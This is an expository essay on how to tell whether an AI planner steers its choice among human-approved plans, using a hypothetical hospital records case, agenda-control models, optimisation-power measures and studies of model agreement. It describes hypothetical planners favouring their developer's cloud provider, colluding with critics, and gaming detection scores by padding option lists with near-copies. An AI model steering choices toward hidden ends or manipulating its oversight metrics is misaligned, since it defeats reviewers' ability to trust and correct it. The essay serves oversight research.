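# The baseline problem: when is a planner's choice among approved plans unsteered?

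## What a planner still decides after its plans pass review

When an AI system proposes plans for people to approve or reject, more than one plan might win approval. The system's choice among those plans makes some outcomes more likely than others, and people who dislike the result may say the system steered it. That charge implies a comparison with an unsteered choice, and the baseline problem is to say what the unsteered choice would have been. Political scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s in committees that have the sole power to put proposals to a vote. Courts face another version when they judge whether a legislature drew an electoral map to help its own party. The problem comes up in AI safety because one scheme for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems depends on separating the power to propose plans from the power to approve them.

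### Proposing, choosing, carrying out

Eric Drexler named the scheme in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other AI systems act as critics, comparing the plans and looking for faults. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a schedule and within a budget, while further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures* (2023), specifies that humans choose among the options and AI systems evaluate and explain them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) keeps this arrangement and adds competition among planners to produce the best proposal, among critics to find problems, and among agents to deliver on time. Large human projects already run in much this way, and Drexler's examples are of that size (building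 a factory, deploying a communications system, developing a drug).

Drexler designed the arrangement to guard against the unitary agent, a single system that both plans and acts. Such an agent has internal goals, its plans may be unreadable and so in effect secret, it may act to overcome opposition, and people may get only one chance to set its goals correctly. Dividing the work removes each of these features. Goals arrive as prompts, so the next prompt can change them. Other systems carry out the plan, so it must be written down outside the planner, and reviewers can reject it if they cannot follow it. Budgets and deadlines limit each task. Because the planner does not carry out its own plan, a bad plan has no effect until somebody approves it.

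None of this requires the planner to be weak or trusted. Drexler notes that the model describes roles and their relations, and that arbitrarily capable AI models could fill any or all of them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective from around the turn of 2026, he holds that trustworthy results come from the structure and do not depend on every component being reliable. Planners, critics and monitors could still collude, but Drexler (2019) had already argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that collusion gets harder as the systems grow more numerous, as their training histories and objectives diverge, and as designers restrict which of them can communicate.

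Even if no critic colludes, every plan is legible, and the people in charge reject any plan that falls short, the planner still chooses among the approved plans.

### Eight designs for a hospital

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group asks an AI system to design a new patient records system. A board of the group's engineers and clinicians checks each design it receives against written requirements for privacy, cost, downtime and the connection to the laboratories, then approves or rejects it. Eight designs would pass. Five of them run on cloud provider A, two on B and one on C. The company that built the AI also owns provider A. The AI proposes one of the five A designs, and the board approves it.

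The planner is the AI system that generates plans and puts one forward. The reviewer is any person or process that passes or rejects a plan, in this case the board. The client is whoever the plan is for, in this case the hospital group; economists would call it the principal. The client and reviewer can be the same person, but when they are not, the reviewer's requirements may only partly reflect what the client wants.

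The eight designs make up the passing set, which is all the plans the reviewer would approve if shown them. The board saw only one design and does not know that there were seven more, or that three of those would have put the hospital's records on somebody else's machines.

A planner's ends are the outcomes its choices are directed at, beyond the task the client gave it. If the task is to design a system that meets the requirements, revenue for provider A would be an end only if the planner's choices were directed at it. The term doesn't imply feelings or awareness, and it applies whether the end came from training, from a developer's instruction that the client cannot see, or from somewhere else. Drexler doubts that bare language models have goals of their own, since their training only improves their prediction of text. But in a note to *Role Architectures*, he allows that further training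 on human feedback could create strong and possibly perverse preferences.

### What a yes leaves open

When the board approves a design, it finds that the design meets the requirements, but it does not rank it against others that would also meet them. The eight designs differ in which company holds the data, how hard it would be to leave that company in ten years, and what skills the hospital will have to hire. The requirements do not cover these matters, perhaps because nobody thought of them or because the board's members could not agree. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information about what the client wants, while a ten-kilobyte design document contains eighty thousand bits. The requirements and ordinary engineering sense determine much of that document, and the planner decides the rest.

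Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how a self-interested proposer can use this kind of discretion. They studied public bodies, such as school districts, that have sole power to propose a budget, which voters can only accept or refuse in a referendum. If voters refuse, a fallback budget that the proposer does not control takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the proposer wants the largest budget it can get, and that each voter has a favourite level of spending and accepts any proposal they like at least as much as the fallback. A voter who dislikes the fallback would therefore approve a range of budgets, and the proposer aims for the highest one that a majority will accept.

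Suppose a single voter would most like to spend 100, cares only about the distance from 100, and faces a fallback of 60 if she rejects the proposal. She likes 140 as much as 60, so she would approve anything between them, and the proposer asks for 140. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, and call the assumption arbitrary and unimportant. A request for 139 would show the same thing.) If the fallback is 40, the proposer can get 160. If it is 90, nothing above 110 will pass. In each case she approves freely and ends up no happier than if there had been no vote.

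A passing set widens as rejection gets more painful, even if the plans' quality stays the same. A hospital whose old records system is failing will approve designs that a hospital with a working one would send back. Garrett and McCubbins describe a similar case without AI in *When Voters Make Laws*, where voters who cannot amend a bond measure may have to choose between overcrowded hospitals and the particular bond on the ballot. Approval shows that the voters prefer the bond to overcrowding, but not that they would have written that bond themselves.

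Romer and Rosenthal assumed that voters fully know the consequences of their choice. Voters who know less can do worse. Lupia (1992) shows conditions under which a sole proposer, facing voters with any degree of uncertainty, leaves them to choose between the status quo and the proposer's own favourite policy. A board that cannot foresee everything a design commits the hospital to is at least close to the position of those voters.

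Approving a plan in stages, as Drexler recommends, is not a sure remedy either. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a legislature that votes on a series of proposals, each tailored to whatever passed before. Even though the voters are sophisticated and the proposer cannot commit to later proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, wherever the series starts. The result requires preferences to meet a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds when the space of possible policies is rich, as in problems of dividing a sum among claimants. It also requires several voters who want different things. Unlike a divided board, a single well-informed reviewer who accepts only improvements cannot end up worse off, by her own standards, than she began.

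These models all assume a proposer with preferences. They show how much discretion a proposer has when its plans need approval, but whether any given planner uses that discretion remains an open question.

### When the reviewer sees a menu

Drexler could fairly object that his reviewers, unlike voters with a single measure on the ballot, compare plans from competing planners and pick one. Competition does reduce the proposer's power, which Romer and Rosenthal themselves trace to the absence of rival proposals. But review often involves less comparison than Drexler describes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts the users of AI agents into five roles (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer), and the hospital's board is an approver. Even software that only makes suggestions narrows the user's options. Holden Karnofsky, in a passage reproduced in *Why Tool AIs Want to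 Be Agent AIs*, describes Google Maps as considering several routes, scoring them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displaying the best. The driver can refuse that route, but the scoring determines which one she sees.

Offering a longer menu moves this decision but doesn't remove it. Drexler discusses advice most carefully in the 2019 report. An adviser optimised for results has a reason to oversell, because advice that nobody takes produces no results. Drexler would instead optimise advice for the results expected if the client accepts it. Those expected results don't depend on how likely the client is to accept, so the adviser gains nothing by pushing. For options that trade cost against benefit and risk, he would use the Pareto criterion, which discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

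The argument is sound for the problem it addresses, manipulation of the client's choice among the options offered, but it doesn't cover how those options are selected. If an A design and a B design promise equally good results once accepted, the adviser's objective ranks them equally and the Pareto criterion keeps both. When the menu has room for only three of eight designs, something other than the objective and the criterion determines which three are included, and all three could run on A.

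### Effects, favouring and steering

A hospital manager who learns who owns provider A could make several complaints, which would require her to show quite different things.

The planner's choice of provider A has effects: A gets the contract, the hospital's engineers learn A's tools, and a later move to B becomes more expensive. A design that used B would have the same kinds of effects, and so would one picked by rolling a die. Because this is true of every possible proposal, objecting that the choice had effects is not a criticism of this planner in particular.

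The manager can say that the planner favoured A. Favouring an outcome means making it likelier than it is under a stated baseline, for whatever reason. A baseline, or reference distribution, is a probability distribution over the passing set that stands for an unsteered choice. Suppose that the planner, given the same request many times, would propose an A design 75 per cent of the time. A blind draw from the eight designs gives A 62.5 per cent of the time, so against that baseline the planner favours A. But if human consultants would choose A from the same designs 90 per cent of the time, then against their habits the planner disfavours A. The manager's claim is therefore incomplete until she names her baseline. It is also a claim about a rate, and one proposal is very little evidence for it, because a planner that picked blindly would also choose A more often than not. Counting the options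 can measure how unusual a choice was, but the count also requires a baseline.

Her most serious complaint is that the planner steered the choice towards A. Steering means favouring an outcome because it serves the planner's own ends, so she has to show both that the planner favoured A and why. A planner can lean towards A without steering for many reasons. Its training text may contain more worked examples for A than for B, or it may generate designs for A early and stop at the first one that meets the requirements. Selection can also produce a lean. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler points out that people spread the systems whose output appeals to them, which creates an incentive for systems to affect the world "even without intent or planning". He compares AI systems to domesticated species, which include tobacco as well as corn. If past clients tended to renew planners that proposed a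 familiar provider, today's planner could lean towards A even though nothing in it was directed at A's revenue.

The company's ownership of A will probably upset the manager more than anything else, but it shows only that the company has a motive. The planner has a corresponding end only if the company's interest shapes what the planner's choices aim at. In that case, its proposals should change when the company's interest does, for instance after the company sells A to a stranger. A planner can also have such an end without steering in a particular case. If all eight designs had run on A, for example, no choice among them could have made the use of A more likely.

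The approval record leaves the manager with three questions. The first is which baseline to hold the planner to when a blind draw and the consultants' habits lead to opposite conclusions. The second concerns the tie-break, which is the rule or process that selects one plan when the stated criteria rank several equally. The planner may log that the eight designs tied on every requirement and that it chose one arbitrarily, but the manager still needs to know whether the choice was arbitrary or influenced by A's interest. The third is how much danger the planner's steering would pose, if it did steer, given that it could choose only among designs the board would have approved anyway.

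## Counting the options to say how unusual a choice was

To say that the planner favoured provider A, the hospital manager needs a way to score how unusual its choice was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed such a score in 2008. He wanted to measure the power of any process that pushes the world towards outcomes it ranks highly, and the same arithmetic works for a planner choosing from eight approved designs. But the most obvious baseline for the score, which treats all the options as equally likely, changes whenever somebody rewrites the list.

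### From a ranking to a number of bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with two ingredients: a ranking of the possible outcomes by the chooser's preferences, and some way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them will do. Take the outcome that came about, count every outcome that ranks at least as high (including that one), and divide by the total. The fraction is the size of the target that the chooser hit. Yudkowsky then takes the base-2 logarithm of its inverse, so that each halving of the target adds one bit:

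bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one obtained)

A chooser scores 3 bits for getting the best of eight outcomes, 2 for the second best, and 0 for the worst. It scores about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million result.

The ranking has to come from somewhere other than the outcome. If someone flips a coin thirty times, the resulting string of heads and tails had about a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, so a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky raises this case and answers that it is worth attributing preferences to something only if they help to predict what happens next. The hospital manager has a ranking before she counts. She suspects that the planner's ends include revenue for A, which puts the five A designs tied for first and the other three tied for last. She can't tell by counting designs whether the planner really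 has that end.

Counting treats every outcome as equally likely. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, drop that assumption. They add a default distribution, which gives each outcome the probability it would have if the chooser did nothing or took some default action. The share of outcomes then becomes a probability:

bits = log₂ (1 ÷ default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one obtained)

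When the default distribution makes all outcomes equally likely, the two formulas agree. Yudkowsky described his number as relative to a prior measure of the "unoptimized probabilities", so the version with a default distribution mostly makes his assumption explicit. The formula gives the planner's bits of departure if the default distribution is a baseline over the passing set and the ranking comes from the planner's ends.

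A comment under the 2023 post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The robot's builder puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If somebody else already tidied the room every other day, the robot would score 1 bit for the same work.

### Three counts of the same choice

All five A designs are equally good for A's revenue, so a random draw from the eight would do as well as the planner did with probability 5/8. The planner's choice departs from that baseline by 0.68 bits, which is less than the 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads.

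But the manager is upset about the provider, not the design. If the baseline gives each of the three providers the same chance, the probability of A is 1/3 and the same choice scores 1.58 bits.

If B's engineers had published ten versions of each of their two designs, differing only in server names, the board would have passed them all. The passing set would then hold five A designs, twenty B designs and one C design. A's share would be 5/26 and the choice would score 2.38 bits, even though nothing about the planner had changed.

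More evidence widens the disagreement. If ten hospitals with the same options each ask the planner for a design, and it proposes A every time, the total is ten times the bits for one choice.

| What the baseline treats as equally likely | Chance of A | Bits for one proposal | Chance of ten A proposals in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight designs | 5/8 | 0.68 | 1 in 110 |
| The three providers | 1/3 | 1.58 | 1 in 59,049 |
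| The 26 designs, after B's near-copies | 5/26 | 2.38 | 1 in 14 million |

Even a careful person could produce a count like the one in the last row. The board would approve a design that differs from another only in its server names, so the passing set, taken literally, held thousands of variants from the start. Counting them as eight designs already depends on somebody's judgement about which differences matter. If B's designs happen to have ten more trivial yes-or-no settings than the others, there are 1,024 variants of a B design for each variant of an A design. A's share then falls to 5 in 2,054, and the choice scores 8.7 bits.

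The result also depends on which plans are counted. Very few ten-kilobyte documents describe a records system that works, so if we counted all possible documents, nearly all of the planner's bits would come from meeting the board's requirements. Counting only the plans that pass removes those bits and leaves only the ones that could concern the manager. Yudkowsky notes that people make a similar adjustment without thinking about it. An obvious solution doesn't impress them, because they compare it with what a reasonably intelligent person would produce, not with random noise.

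Counting the options requires a list of them, and the hospital would most likely get it from the planner. That gives the planner some control over its own score. A planner whose goals included A's revenue could write ten near-copies of every A design. A would then have 50 of the 53 designs, and choosing it would score only 0.08 bits. The planner could also stop looking for alternatives after five A designs, submit those, and score exactly zero. A planner with no interest in A might find B's designs easier to vary, and its long list of them would make an ordinary choice of A look suspicious. One reader of the 2023 post gives an extreme example, in which the list contains "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and a huge number of ways of breaking them. Anything that obeys physics would then look like a superb optimiser.

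An obvious repair is to merge near-copies before counting. This requires a standard of similarity, and sorting the designs by provider, price or the skills the hospital would have to hire produces different groups. Grouping by provider keeps B's renamed servers from changing the count. But if B starts selling under a second brand name, somebody has to decide whether A is one of three providers or one of four.

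### Why equal chances don't settle it

All these counts rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to expect one more than another. In the late 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that this rule may not determine a single answer. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

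Bertrand had three answers, each from a reasonable use of the principle. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, distinguishes them by what somebody throws at the circle:

- **A stick.** Its distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything up to the radius. The chord is long if the stick passes within half a radius of the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
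- **Two pebbles on the circumference.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first pebble. The chord is long if the second pebble lands on the third of the circumference between the other two corners, so the answer is 1/3.
- **One pebble inside the circle.** Draw the chord that has the pebble as its midpoint. It is long if the pebble lands in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

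*The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference. In its setup, the principle requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and many distributions meet that condition.

The paradox also arises with a finite number of chords, so a hospital can't ignore it just because it has only eight designs. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (Churchill and Williams, 2026) rebuilds the paradox from finite lists in which every chord has the same chance of being drawn. One list joins every pair of 100 points spaced evenly around the circle. This gives 4,950 chords, and exactly a third of them are long. Another list uses 100 evenly spaced radii, with the midpoints of 99 chords spaced evenly along each. This gives 9,900 chords, and 49.5 per cent of them are long. Both lists are evenly spread and neither was rigged,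 but the chance of drawing a long chord still depends on which list is used.

In 2014, Sassoli de Bianchi and D. Aerts proposed instead to average over every way of choosing a chord, so that nobody has to pick one. N. Shackel objected, in a monograph on the paradox, that such an average needs probabilities for the ways of choosing, so the same problem recurs at each higher level. Sassoli de Bianchi's reply partly succeeds. He divides the range of possibilities into pieces of equal length and considers any second-level probabilities that shuffling the pieces doesn't change. These all average out to the same uniform distribution, so nobody has to choose between them and there is no regress.

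However, "equal length" already assumes a way of measuring length. Sassoli de Bianchi also proves that no probability distribution can stay the same under both shuffling of equal pieces and arbitrary stretching of the length scale. He concludes that the scale has to come from a physical description of the thing thrown. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), which covers the same kind of average, makes the general point that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing".

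The hospital manager faces the same problem. Provider A has a 5/8 chance of being chosen if the eight designs are equally likely, but a 1/3 chance if the three providers are. No baseline can satisfy both assumptions, and she can't decide between them just by trying to be neutral. With chords, she could check whether someone was producing them by throwing sticks or pebbles. But her baseline describes a choice that never happened, so she has no such process to inspect.

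### Better formulas, same baseline

Perhaps a better formula would be less sensitive. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a score that reflects how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out. Getting the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. So they use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so a good score should not depend on them.

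Their first attempt takes the expected utility of the default distribution, measured upwards from the worst outcome, and finds the fraction of it that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one obtained. Suppose that an A design is worth 1 to the planner's ends and any other design is worth 0. Then all the expected utility comes from A designs, the fraction is 1, and choosing A scores 0 bits. Now add to the list an outcome that has no chance of happening and would be worth −99. The score rises to 0.67 bits. (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that an addition of this kind can push the score arbitrarily low. By their formula, it actually moves the score towards the ordinary count, which here is 0.68. Either way, an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the result.)

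In a follow-up that August, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, set out seven properties they wanted from a score that compares the default distribution with the distribution a chooser's action produces:

1. Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Changing the unit of utility makes no difference.
3. Changing the zero point of utility makes no difference.
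4. If expected utility stays at its default level, the score is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Convex-linearity: tossing a coin to decide between two actions scores the average of their scores. A score has this property exactly when it is an average of scores for single outcomes.
7. The score is "interesting and not weird".

They prove that a score has the first six properties only if it is expected utility, rescaled so that the default scores zero. An example is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. Such a score adds no information to expected utility, so they judge that it fails the seventh property. They say that no score can have all seven properties, but the seventh is an informal judgement, and they later call their result only "moderately strong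 evidence". They then check which properties are missing from each existing proposal, including one from Alex Altair in 2012 and a new one from Scott Garrabrant.

| Proposal | How it scores an action | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, with a default distribution | Average bits of the outcomes it leads to | Continuity, zero at default utility, strict monotonicity |
| The version with utilities | The same, with outcomes weighted by utility above the worst | The same three, and "not weird" |
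| Altair, adapted | Gain in expected utility, divided by the size of the default expected utility | Indifference to the zero point, and "interesting" |
| Garrabrant | Smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would do as well | Convex-linearity |

For the manager, the most awkward problem with Yudkowsky's score is that unsteered choices still average above zero. Suppose again that the planner proposes A 75 per cent of the time. Each A proposal scores 0.68 bits and every other proposal scores zero, so the planner averages 0.51 bits. A blind draw, which by assumption matches the baseline, picks A 62.5 per cent of the time and averages 0.42 bits. The manager should therefore compare the planner's average with 0.42, not with zero.

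Jumps in the score could also mislead her. Suppose the C design includes a component for which C pays A a fee. While the fee is worth slightly less to A than a contract of its own, choosing an A design scores 0.68 bits. If the fee rises by a dollar and the two become equal in value, six of the eight designs are at least as good for A, and the score drops to 0.42 bits.

Garrabrant's proposal avoids both faults. It takes the distribution closest to the default that would serve the chooser's ends at least as well as the chooser's actual behaviour does, and the score is that distribution's distance from the default. (A similar term, with a minus sign, covers choosers that do worse than the default.) The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A blind draw now scores zero. The planner that proposes A 75 per cent of the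 time scores 0.05 bits if the baseline gives the eight designs equal probability, and 0.55 if it gives the three providers equal probability. So even the best of these formulas gives a score ten times as high under one baseline as under the other. It also gives a planner that always proposes A an infinite score under either baseline, because the distance is infinite whenever the new distribution rules out something that the default allowed.

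Some readers disputed the list of properties. One compared a menial job with a successful robbery that pays less. Strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score, although most people would find the robbery harder to pull off. Someone defended the property in a reply, saying that one might want to credit only useful optimisation. They disagreed about whether the score should reflect how hard a result is to reach or how good it is for the chooser.

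Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, raises a related concern about Yudkowsky's original measure, which shows how rare a solution is but not how good. An AI's solution could take ten thousand more bits to find than a human's and be only slightly better, and he doubts that such an AI is one to fear. A commenter added that the bits don't measure effort either. If a subtraction problem and a notoriously hard logic puzzle are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve each, a program gets the same score for solving either one. The manager can therefore use bits of departure to measure how rarely the baseline would have served A so well, but not what the hospital lost or how elaborately the planner worked to get that result.

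Later formal work still takes the baseline as given. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour, then subtracts the accuracy of a uniform distribution, which brings back the problem of what to count. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimiser as a function that takes a starting distribution over states of the world and concentrates it on valuable ones. An optimiser with no power returns the starting distribution unchanged. This definition makes clear what the baseline does, but not where it comes from. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a post on methods that use only a ranking, says that numbering states by their place in the ranking "feels like an unjustified hack", much like choosing a uniform distribution to represent deep uncertainty.

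### The argument over the default distribution

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker disliked having a prior in the definition at all. He reasoned that if the score depends on how surprising a result is, then learning how a system works should lower its score, and nothing would be an optimiser to somebody who knew everything. Another reader agreed, and said that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem, basically". This reader argued that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible score needs different default probabilities for tacos in the two places. But anyone who can set those probabilities already knows what makes some goals harder than others, which is close to what the score was supposed to reveal.

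Defenders replied that Yudkowsky's measure is "necessarily in the context of a prior" and was always meant to be. It expresses how surprised someone would be by a result if they believed that no optimiser was present, a belief assumed only for the calculation. One defender argued that any measure of optimisation needs some account of what would have happened anyway, and that people who try to do without one choose a baseline implicitly while claiming to be objective.

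The defenders' arguments are stronger than Baker's. The default distribution for the tidying robot describes the room without the robot, so studying the robot's circuits doesn't alter it. Learning more about the room can alter it, which may raise or lower the robot's score. For example, the score goes up if the builder becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy. Two people who agree on a baseline, a ranking and an outcome will also calculate the same number of bits, whatever else they know, so the number is definite even though, like speed, it is relative.

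The taco argument still holds after this reply. According to that argument, the formula works once somebody supplies a default distribution, but supplying one is the hard part. The formula is convenient for comparing choices when everyone already agrees on the baseline, but the manager and the company that built the planner don't. She can count providers and the company can count designs. Both calculations will be correct, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. To use it, though, each of them has to state a baseline that the other can attack, which people often don't do when they make an accusation of steering.

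One defender suggested replacing the imagined baseline with an experiment that records what happens to the same messy room with the robot and then without it. This works because the room ends up either tidy or untidy even without the robot. But if the hospital removes its planner, nobody proposes a design. The old records system stays, and since it isn't one of the eight designs, the experiment gives no probabilities for the passing set. To get them, the manager would have to replace the planner with something else, such as a human consultant or a rival planner, and her baseline would then depend on which substitute she picked.

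## Taking the baseline from practice, other planners, inaction or the client

If the hospital manager builds her baseline by replacing the planner, she has to choose a replacement. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* gives a general procedure: choose a reference agent, let it act in the same situation, and use the probabilities of what follows as the reference distribution. The reference agent could, for example, always take a "null action" and let events run their course.

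The hospital has four obvious candidates for the baseline: a competent human consultant, a rival AI planner, inaction, and the hospital group itself if it knew everything relevant about the eight designs. None of them requires the manager to decide how many designs there are. For example, B's engineers can publish any number of renamed copies of B without changing how often a consultant recommends it.

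### What competent people would have proposed

The manager could estimate a baseline from professional practice by giving many consultants the eight designs and the hospital's brief, without telling them why, and recording which design each one recommends. Suppose that 90 per cent recommend an A design. The planner's choice of an A design then departs from practice by log₂(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.15 bits. If ten hospitals make independent requests and the planner proposes an A design every time, the probability of that run under the practice baseline is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35.

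This baseline includes professional knowledge that the written requirements leave out. Consultants may avoid C because its support team is small, or prefer A because most hospital engineers already know its tools. A planner that chooses A for those reasons is doing its job well, but a baseline that treated all providers alike would count that choice as a departure. A distribution of competent human choices is also useful for other purposes, such as building quantilizers, which are AI systems that pick from the top fraction of possible actions instead of taking the best one and so need a distribution to pick from.

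But a precise estimate requires many consultants. If the manager asks ten and nine choose A, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55 per cent to over 99 per cent. Across that interval, the probability of ten A proposals in a row ranges from 1 in 360 to almost 1. If 180 out of 200 choose A, the interval narrows to between 85 and 94 per cent, and the probability of the run is between about 0.2 and 0.5.

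Even with a precise estimate, the manager has little chance of catching a planner that steers towards A. A planner that always proposes A is certain to produce the run of ten, but one that chooses exactly as consultants do would also produce it about a third of the time. She would need to see 44 A proposals in a row before the probability of the second planner producing them fell below 1 in 100. Steering is hard to detect here because, when people already choose A nearly every time, a planner with an interest in A can raise that rate only slightly.

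A baseline from practice also reflects the consultants' habits, good and bad. They may recommend A because they trained on it, because A's sales staff visit more often, or because A pays them. If so, the 90 per cent includes some human steering, and a planner can match it while serving A's revenue. The manager would have shown only that the planner is no worse than the consultants it replaced.

Practice also fails as a baseline when the planner produces a design no person could have written. Suppose a ninth design splits each record between A and B so that neither company can read it alone, using a method that no consultant knows. Practice gives this design a probability of zero, so choosing it scores infinitely many bits, however good the reasons were. The manager could show the design to the consultants and ask whether they would have picked it. That would give her a number, but they would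 then be reviewing a plan they may not fully understand, and their answers would no longer describe what competent people propose. This problem gets worse as planners improve, because they will produce more plans that people could not have.

### What other planners would have proposed

Asking other AI planners is much cheaper. The manager sends the same request to each of them many times and pools the answers. If 40 per cent of the pooled answers propose A, one A proposal scores 1.32 bits, and the probability of getting A in all of ten independent requests is about 0.0001, or 1 in 9,500. Ten A proposals are therefore very unlikely under this baseline, although they were ordinary under the consultants' baseline.

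*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a baseline of this kind to score 105 language models. Each model answered 96 short prompts, such as a request to name a tree in one word, eight times each. A model's score was the average surprisal, in bits, of its answers relative to the pooled answers of all the other models. Parikh added one to every count so that an answer no other model gave would get a high but finite score. The scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 for Phi-4. They measure how rare a model's answers are without ranking the answers by what they are good for, so a high score shows that a model is unusual but not that it is pursuing a goal.

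The pooled answers in the census were far from a neutral spread. Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, hammer 95 per cent for tools, and Toyota 94 per cent for car brands. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent. When Parikh asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Models that did not give the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common. Mustard, for example, made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup.

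Word frequency doesn't explain the agreement. Among the answers given, the favourite was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories, and a chooser that followed word frequency would have picked it about 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with the observed 63 per cent. Parikh could test intermediate stages of training in three families of open models. In these, the largest single move towards the shared answers came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. So models can lean the same way because they were trained by the same methods, even if they have no common goal.

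Researchers dispute how far this agreement extends to longer answers. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), examined more than 70 models on open-ended requests and reported that models repeat themselves and resemble one another. They measured similarity by turning responses into lists of numbers and comparing them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), object that the comparison was too easy, because it set responses to the same prompt against responses to unrelated prompts. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also passed the threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect survives. But nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts as a baseline, so we can't tell whether people would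 have agreed less.

Parikh avoids the problem with similarity scores by counting only exact matches. He found human data for 20 of his categories, and the models were more concentrated than people in 18 of them. In the invented hospital figures, people agree more than the planners do. Parikh's result suggests that this may be the less common case, although one-word answers are very different from ten-kilobyte designs.

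Agreement among planners can hide the steering a manager is looking for. If every planner had learned to favour A, the pool might propose it 95 per cent of the time, and an A proposal would score only 0.07 bits, whether the planners shared a harmless habit or a goal. Excluding other planners from the same company helps only if the preference came from that company. In the census, leaving out a model's relatives barely changed the rankings. The baseline also depends on the wording of the request. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. A manager who asks rival planners to "consider unusual providers" will get a different baseline from one who forwards the hospital's brief.

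The figure of 0.0001 also assumes that every request is a fresh draw from the pool. Suppose four of ten rival planners always propose A and the other six never do. The pool still gives A 40 per cent of the time, but if the manager picks one of those planners at random and asks it ten times, the chance of ten A proposals is also 40 per cent. Individual models can be this consistent. When Parikh asked for a cheese, for example, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight of its runs, although the usual answer was cheddar. The run of ten is therefore strong evidence that the planner's own rate of choosing A is above 40 per cent, which is all that favouring means under this baseline, but it isn't evidence that the planner is unusual among planners. To find that out, the manager has to keep each rival's rate separate.

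### Can models stand in for the consultants?

The manager could save money by asking language models to answer as the two hundred consultants would, but the models may choose differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions, where the players chose their own goals.

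On each turn a player chose one of six potions to attempt, picked its ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contained clues to others. After a practice round the players had 144 free turns, followed by a surprise test on all the recipes. The players weren't paid extra for learning recipes, so the choice of what to attempt was their own. Each model played a text version 50 times.

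Molinaro and colleagues calculated the entropy of each player's choices to measure how varied they were. Entropy is zero for a player who always attempts the same potion and 1.79 for one who attempts all six equally often. People averaged 1.67, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 5.3 potions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both averaged 0.12, equivalent to about 1.1 potions.

| Player | Entropy of goal choices | Chance of repeating the last goal | Correct recipes during free play | Correct recipes in the test |
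|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept brewing it, so it had a high success rate in free play but a low one in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite potion was the first one on the list in all 50 runs, although the experimenters had shuffled which potion came first. People showed no preference for the first potion. If rival planners favour the first provider name in the same way, the manager's baseline would partly reflect the order in which she listed the designs.

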